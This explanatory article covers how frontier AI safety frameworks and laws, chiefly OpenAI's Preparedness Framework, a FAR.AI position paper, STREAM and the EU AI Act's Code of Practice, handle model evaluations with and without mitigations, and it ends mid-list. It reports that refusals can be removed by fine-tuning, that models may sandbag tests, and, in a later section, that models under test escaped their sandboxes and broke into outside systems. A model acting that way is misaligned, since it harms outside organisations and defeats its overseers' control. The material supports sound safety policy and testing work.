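# How AI safety laws treat evaluations of models before and after mitigation

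## What evaluations before and after mitigation measure

A safety evaluation tests whether an AI model could help someone do serious harm, or do it on its own, and how the model responds when asked for that help. Developers run these tests on their most capable models, which laws usually call frontier models, in areas like biological weapons and hacking. Since 2023, the US federal government, California, New York, the European Union and China have adopted or debated rules requiring developers to run these tests or report on them.

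An evaluation's result depends heavily on whether the model is tested before or after the developer adds mitigations, which are measures to stop the model from causing harm. The same model can look dangerous without them and harmless with them. If a law requires testing but doesn't specify which version to test, the developer can choose.

### From trained model to product

Most frontier models are large language models. In the first stage, pretraining, the developer trains a neural network to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, and the network picks up whatever chemistry, biology and programming the text contains. The result is a base model, which is good at continuing a document but poor at following instructions. In post-training, the developer turns the base model into an assistant, partly by showing it examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning) and partly by rewarding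 answers that people prefer (reinforcement learning from human feedback). The developer then usually runs the model on its own servers and sells access through a chat application or an API, which lets other companies' software send requests to the model. Some developers instead publish the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, so that anyone with the hardware can run a copy.

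A developer can add mitigations at each of these steps. Before pretraining, it can remove hazardous documents from the training data. During post-training, it can teach the model to decline dangerous requests, which is called refusal training. On the server, it can add filters, often separate models that block requests and answers they classify as dangerous. It can also limit access, for instance by offering the strongest features only to vetted customers. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), the company's plan for handling catastrophic risks, lists redacted training data, refusals and release to trusted users among the possible mitigations. If the developer publishes the weights, users can run the model on their own machines without the filters or access limits. They can also undo refusal training by fine-tuning the model, which means training it a little further on new examples.

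These layers can fail separately, as SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows. SecureBio, which tests AI models for biological risk, received variants of one OpenAI model in different set-ups: with the biological filters off, with both the filters and the model's own biological mitigations removed, and with everything on, as customers would use it. With everything on, the model refused SecureBio's requests for help in evading screening. With only the filters off, an early variant rarely refused them. Testing only the finished product would have missed this weakness because the filters hid it. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant, which refused every request.

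### What each test measures

A pre-mitigation evaluation tests what a model can do when mitigations are absent or switched off. The result is normally a measure of ability, such as the share of laboratory questions the model answers correctly or the number of hacking exercises it completes. A post-mitigation evaluation tests the model with its mitigations in place, as users will encounter it. A common result is the compliance rate, the share of dangerous requests that the model answers instead of refusing.

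Neither number can replace the other. A model with no ability in chemistry might answer all 100 requests without helping anyone. If testers give an ability test to a model with its mitigations on, each refusal counts as a wrong answer, so the score is too low when the model refuses questions it could have answered correctly.

A robustness test checks whether mitigations hold when someone tries to defeat them, usually with a jailbreak, a prompt written to make the model answer something it would otherwise refuse. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published with the model, has a chapter on robustness with one set of static jailbreaks and another of attacks spread over several turns of conversation. The difference between a robustness test and an ordinary post-mitigation test is easy to lose in a summary. A low compliance rate on plain requests shows that the model refuses people who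 simply ask, but it doesn't show whether a determined attacker could get around those refusals.

### The helpful-only model

The terms "pre-mitigation" and "post-mitigation" fit filters well enough, because the developer adds filters to a finished model and a tester can switch them off. Refusal training is harder to separate from the rest of the training. A developer may teach a model to follow instructions and to refuse dangerous ones in the same round of post-training, so no saved copy has all of the ability and none of the refusals. The base model hasn't had refusal training, but it also lacks much of the training that makes the product useful, so testing it may understate what the finished model can do.

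In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, a position paper from the research organisation FAR.AI, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) accept that a developer may not have a separate version of a model from before it added mitigations. In that case, they write, the developer must make a helpful-only model, a version trained to comply with all requests, to stand in for the model without mitigations. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which revises the 2023 document, has a similar provision. The company tests a version with a negligible rate of safety-based refusals, and notes that this "may require a separate model variant".

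A stand-in may still refuse some requests, which makes the ability score too low. Bowen and colleagues found this in a cybersecurity study by Meta, in which models tested "without guardrails" kept refusing. The extra training might also damage the model's skills. Under the definition that Bowen and colleagues use, a pre-mitigation model must be at least roughly as capable as the released one in uncontroversial areas, where neither refuses. Testers can check this by comparing the two on harmless tasks. A helpful-only model that does clearly worse on them is unlikely to show the worst case on other tasks.

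To undo the removal of hazardous documents from the training data, a developer would have to retrain the model with those documents included, which is very expensive for a frontier model. In practice, the helpful-only version will have the same gaps in its knowledge, so a "pre-mitigation" score will already include the benefit of the data removal. That seems reasonable for estimating what a thief could do with stolen weights, because the thief would face the same gaps, at least until they fine-tuned the model on the missing material.

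The helpful-only model is also a security risk. Bowen and colleagues point out that someone who steals unmitigated weights bypasses every protection on the public product, and that the danger is greatest for organisations that keep unmitigated models for research.

Much testing happens on model versions that are neither clearly pre-mitigation nor clearly post-mitigation. OpenAI reports in its entry in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* that it gave more than 100 outside testers snapshots of GPT-4o before its launch, taken at different stages of training and of "safety mitigation maturity". Results from a snapshot are hard to interpret without knowing which mitigations that snapshot had.

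### Why both results are lower bounds

Elicitation means drawing out a model's full ability during testing, for example by writing better prompts, giving the model tools or fine-tuning it for the task. A model can fail a test only because nobody found the right prompt. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, which evaluates frontier models, lists among the shared elements an intention to evaluate models without underestimating their full capabilities.

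Testers can try to measure a model's full capabilities, but they can't be sure they have succeeded. In its 2023 framework, OpenAI planned to test base models with tailored prompts, and also versions fine-tuned for a particular misuse, to approximate the "worst known case". Someone may later find a technique that reveals a worse one. In one of the framework's example scenarios, the team discovers a much more effective prompting technique and then forecasts that cybersecurity risk will reach the highest level within six months. In the 2025 revision, OpenAI treats any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on the capabilities that may emerge in real use. It also allows for sandbagging, where a model performs worse in a test than it would in real conditions. If testers cannot overcome sandbagging, OpenAI proposes to assume a conservative upper bound on what the model would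 otherwise have scored.

Post-mitigation results have the same weakness for a different reason, because testers can only try the attacks they think of. Jailbreak techniques keep changing, as Bowen and colleagues note, so no test can cover them all. An attacker could therefore extract at least as much harm as the testers did.

Both kinds of test therefore give stronger evidence that a model can do something harmful than that it can't. A model that completes a hacking exercise has the ability, but one that fails might have succeeded with a more skilled or more patient tester. Anyone who relies on a reassuring result needs to know how hard the testers tried, with what tools and for how long, which a score alone doesn't show.

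However, the lower bound applies to performance on the test, and a test score can lead evaluators to overestimate or underestimate real-world danger. A model may do very well on written virology questions and still be of little use to a novice in a laboratory. OpenAI describes its automated tests as proxies, and its 2025 framework relies on "holistic judgment" of all the evidence to determine whether a model has crossed a danger threshold.

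### Where the terms come from

The terms "pre-mitigation" and "post-mitigation" go back to the framework that OpenAI published on 18 December 2023. It centred on a Scorecard with four categories of risk: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. In each category the model would receive two grades on a scale of low, medium, high and critical, one for pre-mitigation risk and one for post-mitigation risk. OpenAI committed to running the same evaluations for both grades on different versions of the model, so that any difference between the grades would reflect the mitigations. In the sample Scorecard, which uses invented results, the grade for persuasion falls from medium before mitigation to low after it.

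If a model's pre-mitigation grade was "high" or above, OpenAI had to strengthen its protections against theft of the model. The post-mitigation grade determined whether OpenAI could release the model or continue working on it. OpenAI could deploy a model only if that grade was "medium" or below, and could develop it further only if the grade was "high" or below. Restricting access to trusted parties could count towards lowering the grade, so a post-mitigation "medium" could reflect who was allowed to use the model as much as the model itself.

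In February 2025, OpenAI still used post-mitigation scores in an update on its voluntary commitments for the Paris AI summit (OpenAI, 2025). Its revised Preparedness Framework of 15 April 2025 replaced them. OpenAI dropped the levels "low" and "medium", saying they had played no operational part, and kept two capability thresholds. A model reaches High if its abilities significantly increase existing routes to severe harm, and Critical if they open an unprecedented route. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI announced that a Capabilities Report, on whether a model has crossed a threshold, had replaced the old Scorecard. It also announced a new Safeguards Report, which sets out how severe harm could come about, which mitigations address each route, how well they work and what risk remains. An internal Safety Advisory Group then judges whether the mitigations "sufficiently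 minimize" the risk, and the company's leadership decides.

There is a sensible case for the change, because rerunning an ability test on a protected model does not measure safeguards such as monitoring that catches a malicious user after the fact, or rules on who may open an account. The Safeguards Report can cover these measures, but it does not produce a grade on the same scale as the ability result, so outsiders can no longer compare grades from before and after mitigation to see how much the mitigations achieved. OpenAI's promise to publish information on mitigations also covers only models beyond the High threshold, whereas the Scorecard had a post-mitigation column for every category at every level.

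Critics objected to the looseness of the new standard. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called it very unclear what level of assurance would suffice. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* conceded that the lower levels might have had no practical function, but regretted losing them as a scale for thinking about how dangerous different models were. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) stated their conclusion in their title, *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*.

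In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework again because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds first outlined there, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published that November, still follows the 2025 structure, treating capabilities and mitigations in separate parts.

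### Kinds of legal text

OpenAI wrote its own framework and can rewrite it. Governments have other instruments, which differ in whom they bind and how easy they are to change.

- A statute is a law that a legislature has passed. It binds the companies it covers, and changing it takes another vote. The EU's AI Act is formally a "regulation", but it works like a statute that applies directly in every member state.
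- An executive order is an instruction from the US president to federal agencies. It can place duties on companies only through powers that the president already has, and a later president can revoke it.
- A code of practice fills in detail that a statute leaves open. The AI Act, as Bowen and colleagues observe, defers much of its implementation to such a code. Companies choose whether to sign, and those that sign can use the code to show that they comply with the Act.
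- A technical standard is a specification from a standards body, for example on how to conduct a test. It is voluntary unless a law or a regulator makes it compulsory.
- A bill is a proposal before a legislature and binds nobody. California's SB 1047 passed both chambers in 2024 and remained a bill, because the governor vetoed it.

Companies often address several of these texts at once. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework explaining how its practices align with a statute, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, and with the EU's code of practice.

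## The case for disclosing both results, and the standard it sets

Any of these instruments could require a developer to disclose what a model can do before mitigation, how it behaves afterwards, both, or neither. In a March 2025 position paper, Bowen and colleagues argue that developers should have to disclose both results to government, because the two together support decisions that neither can support alone.

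### Four combinations of ability and refusal

Bowen and colleagues sort models by whether the unmitigated model has dangerous abilities and whether the finished version reliably refuses dangerous requests. Together, these findings affect how much access the developer can safely give. An API gives users the least access and published weights give them the most. A fine-tuning service falls in between, because customers can train their own copy of the model but the weights stay on the developer's servers.

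| Ability before mitigation | Refusal after mitigation | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| No dangerous ability found | Strong | Probably safe to offer through an API or as open weights |
| No dangerous ability found | Weak | May still be safe to release, but the developer needs stronger mitigations before it releases a more capable model |
| Dangerous | Strong | May be safe through a restricted API; no open weights, no fine-tuning access until the mitigations are highly reliable, and strong protection against theft |
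| Dangerous | Weak | No release in any form until the developer has strengthened the mitigations |

Outsiders who know only that a model refuses reliably can't tell whether publishing its weights would be safe, because that depends on what the model can do once someone removes the refusals. Knowing only that the model has dangerous abilities is enough to rule out open weights, but not to judge whether a monitored API would be acceptable.

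Removing the refusals takes little effort. In an appendix, Bowen and colleagues describe fine-tuning five of Meta's Llama 3 models on 55 harmful requests with detailed answers. One mid-sized model had refused 99% of the requests in AdvBench, a standard set of harmful prompts. After fine-tuning, it refused none of them, and its score on multiple-choice chemistry questions fell only from 54% to 52%. A larger model's refusal rate fell from 85% to 6%, while its chemistry score stayed at 64%. Anyone who downloads the weights can do the same, so a low compliance rate for an open-weight model applies only when users leave the model unmodified.

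The experiment gives weaker evidence that the fine-tuned models became more useful to an attacker. On open-ended chemistry questions, they refused far less often, but accuracy rose in only one of the five models and fell in the three smallest. Bowen and colleagues doubted that this score measured ability as well as the multiple-choice test did. Some of the models may also have given wrong answers where they had previously refused.

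Models behind an API are harder to alter, though fine-tuning services weaken that protection. Companies moderate the training examples that customers upload, but Bowen and colleagues cite several studies in which researchers got past the moderation. They also warn that attacks developed on open-weight models may work on closed ones.

### The case study of four models

Bowen and colleagues illustrated the scheme by applying it to four models that were prominent at the time. All four are now obsolete, so the study is mainly of interest for its method.

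Companies keep unmitigated versions private, so the researchers estimated ability from the released models. They used the roughly 400 multiple-choice questions in WMDP-Chem, the chemistry part of a test called the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. The questions cover knowledge that could help someone make a weapon, but they are worded mildly enough that the models almost never refused to answer.

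To measure compliance, they had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open-ended requests like those a malicious user might make. They kept only the 39 requests that Llama Guard, a classifier for harmful text, labelled unsafe. StrongREJECT, an automated grader, then evaluated the models' answers.

| Model | Accuracy on multiple-choice questions | Compliance with dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 70–75% | about 50% |
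| o1 (OpenAI) | 70–75% | 10–15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 55% | 10–15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (Google) | 45% | 10–15% |

Readers who saw only the ability results would have put GPT-4o and o1 in the same class, although GPT-4o answered several times as many dangerous requests. If they had seen only the refusal results, they would have grouped o1 with Claude and Gemini and missed that it knew considerably more chemistry.

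Whether these models were suitable for deployment depends on how much ability counts as dangerous. If the limit is 60% accuracy, OpenAI should have strengthened GPT-4o's mitigations before deploying it. It could perhaps have offered o1 through an API, and Claude and Gemini might have been safe to release even as open weights. If the limit is 80%, all four might have been suitable for deployment, and GPT-4o's high compliance would instead be a warning about later models. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, a summary published that July (Bowen, Dombrowski et al., 2025), calls the study's limits of 60% accuracy and 20% compliance arbitrary and says that the study is not a formal safety evaluation. If a developer may choose its own limit and disclose only whether a model is above it, that choice can determine whether the model appears dangerous.

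The study's main weakness is that it contains no true pre-mitigation result for any of the four models. Its accuracy figures are lower bounds because they come from mitigated models, and the developers might have obtained higher scores from helpful-only versions.

The compliance figures come from only 39 requests. A model with a rate of 10–15% answered four to six of them, which is too few to rank o1, Claude and Gemini against one another. GPT-4o answered about 20, a difference too large to attribute to chance. The researchers used no jailbreaks, so they didn't test robustness.

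### A worked example

An invented example shows how ability, compliance and robustness combine. Suppose a helpful-only model gives a correct and usable answer to 72% of a set of dangerous requests. The released version complies with 12% of the same requests when asked directly, and testers using jailbreaks overcome 30% of its refusals.

Harmful success is the share of requests that end with the user holding a correct, dangerous answer. If the three rates are independent, it works out as follows:

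- **Without mitigations:** the model complies with everything, so harmful success is 72%.
- **In ordinary use:** the model must both comply and know the answer, so harmful success is 0.72 × 0.12, or about 9%.
- **Under attack:** the model complies with the original 12% plus 30% of the 88% it would have refused, which makes 38.4%. Harmful success is 0.72 × 0.384, or about 28%.

A developer could truthfully publish any of these figures. The 9% applies to casual misuse of the public product, the 28% to an attacker with the testers' skills, and the 72% to someone who has stolen the weights and can remove the refusals. Publishing only the 9% would hide that a moderately skilled attacker can roughly triple that rate.

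The independence assumption may well be wrong. A model might refuse most firmly on the subjects it knows best, or comply mainly with easy requests that it answers well. With the same three rates, harmful success could be anywhere from zero to 12% in ordinary use and from about 10% to 38% under attack. Multiplying published rates therefore gives only a rough estimate. To find the real figure, testers have to attack the mitigated model and check whether the answers they extract are correct.

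### From recommendations to six questions

Bowen and colleagues recommend three kinds of test. The developer measures the model's dangerous abilities without mitigations, then checks whether the finished model refuses dangerous requests. It also tests how easily someone could get around the mitigations by using jailbreaks, a fine-tuning service or, for an open-weight model, by modifying the weights directly. They recommend the last two tests even for models with no dangerous abilities, because later models may depend on the same mitigation methods.

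They ask companies to disclose less to the public than to government. At a minimum, a company should tell the public whether its model has crossed a set ability threshold, as Anthropic did for Claude 3 and 3.5. Their July summary adds that companies should consider publishing the scores, as OpenAI did for o1. Where detail would create a security risk, the company would give its full methods and results confidentially to a trusted government body, such as an AI safety institute, which would write a public summary. Government testers would also get access to the unmitigated model so that they could check the company's claims.

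The authors wanted these duties in law because the companies they surveyed rarely evaluated both versions. They thought such a law was politically feasible and cited a draft of the EU's code of practice that required the comparison. But they didn't expect legislators to include the requirement by default, and California's SB 1047 did not explicitly include it.

Six questions turn these recommendations into a test for any law:

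1. Does the law require the developer to evaluate the model for dangerous abilities?
2. Must the developer test a version without mitigations?
3. Must it test the version with mitigations, as users will meet it?
4. Must it test whether the mitigations hold under attack?
5. How much detail must it report?
6. Who receives the report, and who can check it?

The answers have to come from the text of the law. A general duty to "assess catastrophic risk" answers the first question but leaves the next three open, even if every careful developer would test both versions anyway. Answers to the fifth range in strictness from a statement that a model is below a threshold to a set of scores with the methods behind them. The sixth matters because readers of even a detailed report have to trust the company that wrote it if nobody outside can rerun a test or inspect the model.

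### Newer standards for reporting

Bowen and colleagues set out which results a developer should disclose, but say less about how to describe them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) gives much of that detail. STREAM is a voluntary standard for reporting evaluations, developed in consultation with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Its first version covers only benchmark tests of chemical and biological ability, not red-teaming or studies of how much a model helps human participants.

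Several of STREAM's criteria concern mitigation. A report must identify each version tested and state whether it was identical to the released one and whether it had a full, reduced or minimal set of mitigations. It must also list the mitigations active in each evaluation and disclose whether testers tried to bypass them. For full credit, the developer must describe how hard the testers tried, for example in hours of work, or explain why they made no attempt. If the developer tested only an earlier or alternative version, full credit also requires an estimate of how its abilities differ from those of the released model.

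In STREAM, McCaslin and colleagues write that developers should ideally evaluate models both with and without mitigations. But STREAM grades the quality of reporting, so a developer that tested only the mitigated version can still score well on the relevant criteria by saying so clearly. One criterion covers results under alternative conditions, such as different levels of mitigation, and a developer that ran no such tests can earn full credit by explaining why. Under STREAM, readers can therefore see when a result is missing, whereas Bowen and colleagues would require the developer to produce it.

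It matters which version was tested because the unmitigated model doesn't always score higher. McCaslin and colleagues point to OpenAI's report on o1, in which the post-mitigation version did better than the pre-mitigation version on two chemical and biological tests, perhaps because helpful-only training had made the pre-mitigation version less capable. A law that required only a pre-mitigation score could therefore lead regulators to underestimate the model, and a second score from the released version would help reveal the error.

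*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied STREAM to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. It found that developers already disclosed many of the details, though seldom all in one place. At least one of the reports met 16 of the 23 criteria at least in part, but for any single evaluation the Gemini report met no more than 5 of 19 applicable criteria. None of the three gave full details of elicitation. All three predate STREAM, and Reed and colleagues chose them because they were among the most detailed available, so they probably disclose more than is typical of the industry.

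Reed and colleagues also show how much a score can depend on a test's format. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology test in which the model had to pick one correct answer. When the test's designers required the models to find every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier format, rather than any mitigation, had hidden o3's improvement. If a developer uses different formats before and after mitigation, readers can't attribute the difference in scores to the mitigations.

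Other work addresses related parts of the problem. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance on the website of Canada's industry department, asks evaluators to state an evaluation's purpose and document its metrics, datasets and protocols. FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compares how well providers' mitigations resist widely available jailbreaks, and sets a minimum standard for them. IAPS's *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use* offers a common format for reports on models that companies use internally, designed to suit the rules in California, New York and the EU. The IAPS guide cites Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which was available inside the company for at least six weeks before the public announcement. Testing the version customers will receive reveals little about the risk during that period if staff are using a version with fewer mitigations.

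### Objections to requiring both

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to operate in a given setting. A developer could build one by showing either that the unmitigated model can't do serious harm or that the finished model reliably refuses to. Some people therefore doubt that a developer needs both results to justify a release. Bowen and colleagues reply that evaluations should also inform strategy. Refusal tests on a harmless model show whether the mitigations are ready for a more capable one, and ability tests on a well-protected model show what to expect if the protection fails.

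The reply is convincing when a developer relies on refusals, because the developer's argument covers only people who use the model through the intended route. It does not cover someone who steals the weights or finds a new jailbreak, and the harm that person could do depends on the model's underlying ability. The reply is less convincing for a clearly harmless model, because the refusal test would mostly provide information about future models, which may have different mitigations. A legislature that wanted to limit costs could reasonably require refusal and robustness tests only above a certain level of ability.

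Such an exemption would work only if ability tests could show that a model is harmless. Critics such as Barnett and Thiergart, whom Bowen and colleagues cite, doubt that they can. Bowen and colleagues reply that policymakers should leave a safety margin above the measured result, but they don't say how large. To set a margin, a regulator would need to know how much elicitation the testers did, and Reed and colleagues found that information incomplete in all three reports.

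Developers have already had to act under this uncertainty. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports that OpenAI activated extra mitigations for GPT-5-Thinking and ChatGPT Agent as a precaution, without definitive evidence that they were needed. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under a stricter safety level because it couldn't rule out that further testing would show dangerous abilities. Once a developer can no longer argue that its model is incapable of serious harm, its safety case depends on the mitigations, and the robustness test becomes the most important of the three.

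The proposal also barely addresses misalignment, where a model pursues goals its developers didn't intend. Bowen and colleagues acknowledge that they designed it mainly for misuse, and that ability tests may reveal little about a model that deceives its testers. A compliance rate can't measure harmful actions a model takes on its own initiative while carrying out an innocent request.

Testers can still use a before-and-after comparison for some of this behaviour. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an evaluation of how often a model tries to break into computer systems outside its task. OpenAI found that this tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the system prompt and surrounding software used in ChatGPT. The company tested its own model and gives the reduction as a best case. Even so, the finding suggests that results for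 misaligned behaviour can depend on the version and set-up as strongly as results for misuse do, and that a disclosure rule should cover both kinds of result.

Publishing detailed results could show attackers which models are worth attacking and which methods work. Bowen and colleagues' solution is to publish thresholds and give the full results to government. McCaslin and colleagues would let developers leave sensitive details out of the public report if an independent third party received those details and confirmed this in the report. Both solutions require the public to trust an intermediary.

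The risk is also limited to certain details. A working jailbreak or a list of test questions about weapons could help an attacker. The name of the version tested, the number of questions and the list of active mitigations would be of little use, so security is a weak reason for a developer to withhold them.

### The danger of running unmitigated models

To produce the pre-mitigation result, someone has to create and run a model without its usual protections. Bowen and colleagues recommend strong security and restricted access to keep outsiders away from it. In the summer of 2026, three organisations found that they also had to stop models from escaping the test environment.

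On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets. To estimate the models' maximum hacking ability, OpenAI had reduced their tendency to refuse hacking tasks and switched off the classifiers that block such activity in its products. The models broke in to look for solutions to the test.

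OpenAI found in its later review that it had not run its monitors on these evaluations. The monitors read the models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, and OpenAI estimated that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. The company had also missed earlier signs that models were getting out of their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), which drew on OpenAI's technical account.

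The disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company's models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. The test instructions told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The models ran without the classifiers and monitoring used in Anthropic's public products, but they still had their safety training and were not helpful-only versions. Removing only the outer layers of mitigation was therefore enough to create the danger. Anthropic concluded that testing without these layers "is safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained", and that the mitigations on its public models would have blocked the behaviour.

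The third case involved a government tester, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). In 10 of 122 runs of its hacking exercises, AI agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Scientific American, AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cybersecurity filters to test their full ability, so the agents didn't need to break out. AISI had no purpose-built system for monitoring the tests live. It wrote in its technical report that the attempts failed and that it knew of no real-world harm, as quoted by Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI.

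These incidents complicate the recommendation that governments should receive unmitigated models, since AISI is the kind of body that would receive them. The risk comes from pre-mitigation tests in which a model can run code and reach a network, which are also the tests that reveal the most about hacking ability. A model answering multiple-choice chemistry questions with no tools cannot attack anyone.

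Testers can also keep some protections in place without distorting the results. They have to remove refusals and blocking filters, but they can keep the model on a sealed network if the exercise was built to run inside it, and they can use a monitor that alerts staff without changing the model's answers. OpenAI now requires monitoring of the model's reasoning in every evaluation that gives tools to a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. A law that requires testing without mitigations could impose a similar duty on both developers and government testers.

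## The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act requires developers to evaluate their most capable models, but it doesn't specify whether to test them with mitigations on or off. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 fills in much of the missing detail. Developers that follow it must give regulators a comparison much like the one Bowen and colleagues recommended, although the wording isn't entirely clear about whether the comparison must include a model without mitigations. The public may receive a summary or nothing.

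### What the Act requires

The duty to evaluate applies to general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. A general-purpose model can perform a wide range of tasks. Systemic risk means large-scale risk, for example to public health, security or fundamental rights, that is specific to the most capable of these models. Regulators presume that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a measure of computing work.

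Article 55 of the Act sets out what the developers of these models must do. The Future of Life Institute's *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* reproduces the text, which contains four duties:

- The developer must evaluate the model using standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. This includes conducting and documenting adversarial testing.
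- It must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, whether they come from the model's development, release or use.
- It must keep track of serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.
- It must protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

Article 55 doesn't specify which version of the model to evaluate. "Adversarial testing" could mean either posing as an attacker to see what help an unmitigated model would give, or trying to break through the mitigations on a finished one. A developer could therefore run every test on the finished product and argue that it had complied. The Commission might reply that leading developers also test unmitigated versions, so a protocol without such a test falls short of the state of the art. That argument would weaken if those developers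 stopped testing unmitigated versions.

The Act also separately requires developers to keep the technical documentation covered by Annex XI. They must supply it to the AI Office and national authorities on request, according to the European Commission's published answers to common questions. The Code includes a standard form for this documentation, which covers areas such as architecture, training methods, data and energy use, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Under the Code's safety chapter, developers must also keep a detailed description of their evaluations and mitigations for at least ten years after a model's launch. A duty to describe tests doesn't require developers to run any particular test, so which version of a model they test still depends on the rules for evaluations.

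### Signing the Code, or complying another way

The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Only the last is specific to models with systemic risk. The Commission appointed independent experts to draft the Code, and they consulted developers, civil society and other specialists. In the statement that opens *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's online edition of the text, the experts write that they expected the chapter to apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. They also warn that hundreds of models could pass the computing threshold within a few years, so that it would no longer identify only the most advanced ones.

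The Commission's list of signatories includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Signatories can rely on the Code only until the EU has a harmonised standard, a European technical standard adopted at the Commission's request. After that, a developer that follows the standard will be presumed to comply with the duties the standard covers.

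A company that doesn't sign the Code has the same duties under Article 55 as a signatory. It must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. The Commission can demand documents for this purpose, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. But a non-signatory doesn't have to write a report in the Code's format, and Article 55 doesn't explicitly require it to compare a model with and without mitigations.

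In practice, the Code may also influence what the Commission accepts from non-signatories. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* draws on his experience representing AI developers. It concludes from those requests that the AI Office expects developers either to have signed the Code or to meet the terms of its three chapters in another way. If so, a non-signatory that tested only its finished product would have to explain why this was as good as what the Code requires.

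Developers of models released since 2 August 2025 had to comply with the rules from the start, while developers of older models have until 2 August 2027. The Commission could not enforce the rules for the first year.

### Testing a model before launch

Signatories first write a framework for managing systemic risk, similar in purpose to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The framework defines tiers of risk by what a model can do and outlines the mitigations the developer would need at each tier. Every signatory must consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It must also look for other systemic risks. For each risk, it writes scenarios for how the harm could happen.

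While developing a model, the company can use lighter tests, such as automated ones, at points it has chosen in advance. It must complete a full assessment before placing the model on the EU market. Appendix 3 of the *Safety & Security Chapter* sets the standard for the evaluations in that assessment.

**Elicitation.** Appendix 3.2 requires testers to use at least state-of-the-art techniques so that they don't underestimate the model's abilities, even when the model underperforms on purpose. Examples include better prompts, more computing time per answer, extra tools and fine-tuning. At a minimum, testers must match what attackers in the developer's risk scenarios could do to draw out those abilities, and how customers will use the model, for instance by giving it the same tools.

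The duty to match attackers means that testers of an open-weight model have to fine-tune away most of its refusals before testing it, because attackers can do the same. Bowen and colleagues did this with Llama 3. For a model behind an API, what testers have to do depends on whether the scenarios include someone who steals the weights. A developer that considers only paying customers could argue that testing with jailbreaks is enough.

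Under Appendix 3.4 of the Code, evaluation teams must have adequate access to the model. This includes, "as appropriate", access to the version with the fewest safety mitigations, such as a helpful-only version "if it exists". The developer must take account of the security risk this creates. Teams must also have enough time, computing power and staff. The Code gives 20 business days as an example of a suitable period for most evaluations.

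Appendix 3.3 of the Code of Practice requires developers to assess how well their safety mitigations work, including under jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks. They must consider whether the mitigations work as planned, whether anyone has got around them, and how likely they are to become more or less effective. The more a developer relies on mitigations when it judges the risk acceptable, the more thorough these tests must be. A developer that argues its model has no dangerous abilities can therefore do much less testing than one whose case depends on refusals and filters.

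This sliding scale relies on the ability test being accurate. If poor elicitation makes a dangerous model look harmless, the developer will have a reason to test its mitigations lightly, and light testing will leave the original error undetected.

The Code guards against this by requiring a safety margin. When a developer decides whether a risk is acceptable, the margin must allow for weak elicitation and for the chance that someone will circumvent or switch off the mitigations. Like Bowen and colleagues, the Code doesn't specify the size of the margin. It requires only that the margin be appropriate and that the developer justify it. If the risk is unacceptable with the margin included, the developer must hold back or restrict the model, add mitigations and repeat the assessment.

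### What goes into the Model Report

The developer sends its findings to the AI Office in a Safety and Security Model Report. The report must explain in detail why the developer considers the remaining risk acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that judgment would no longer hold. It must also describe each version of the model that the developer sells or uses, including differences in their mitigations. These descriptions matter when a company offers vetted customers a model with weaker filters, because a compliance rate for the public version wouldn't apply to the version they use.

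Most of the evidence comes under Measure 7.3. The developer must report:

- a comparison of systemic risks "with safety and security mitigations implemented and with the model fully elicited";
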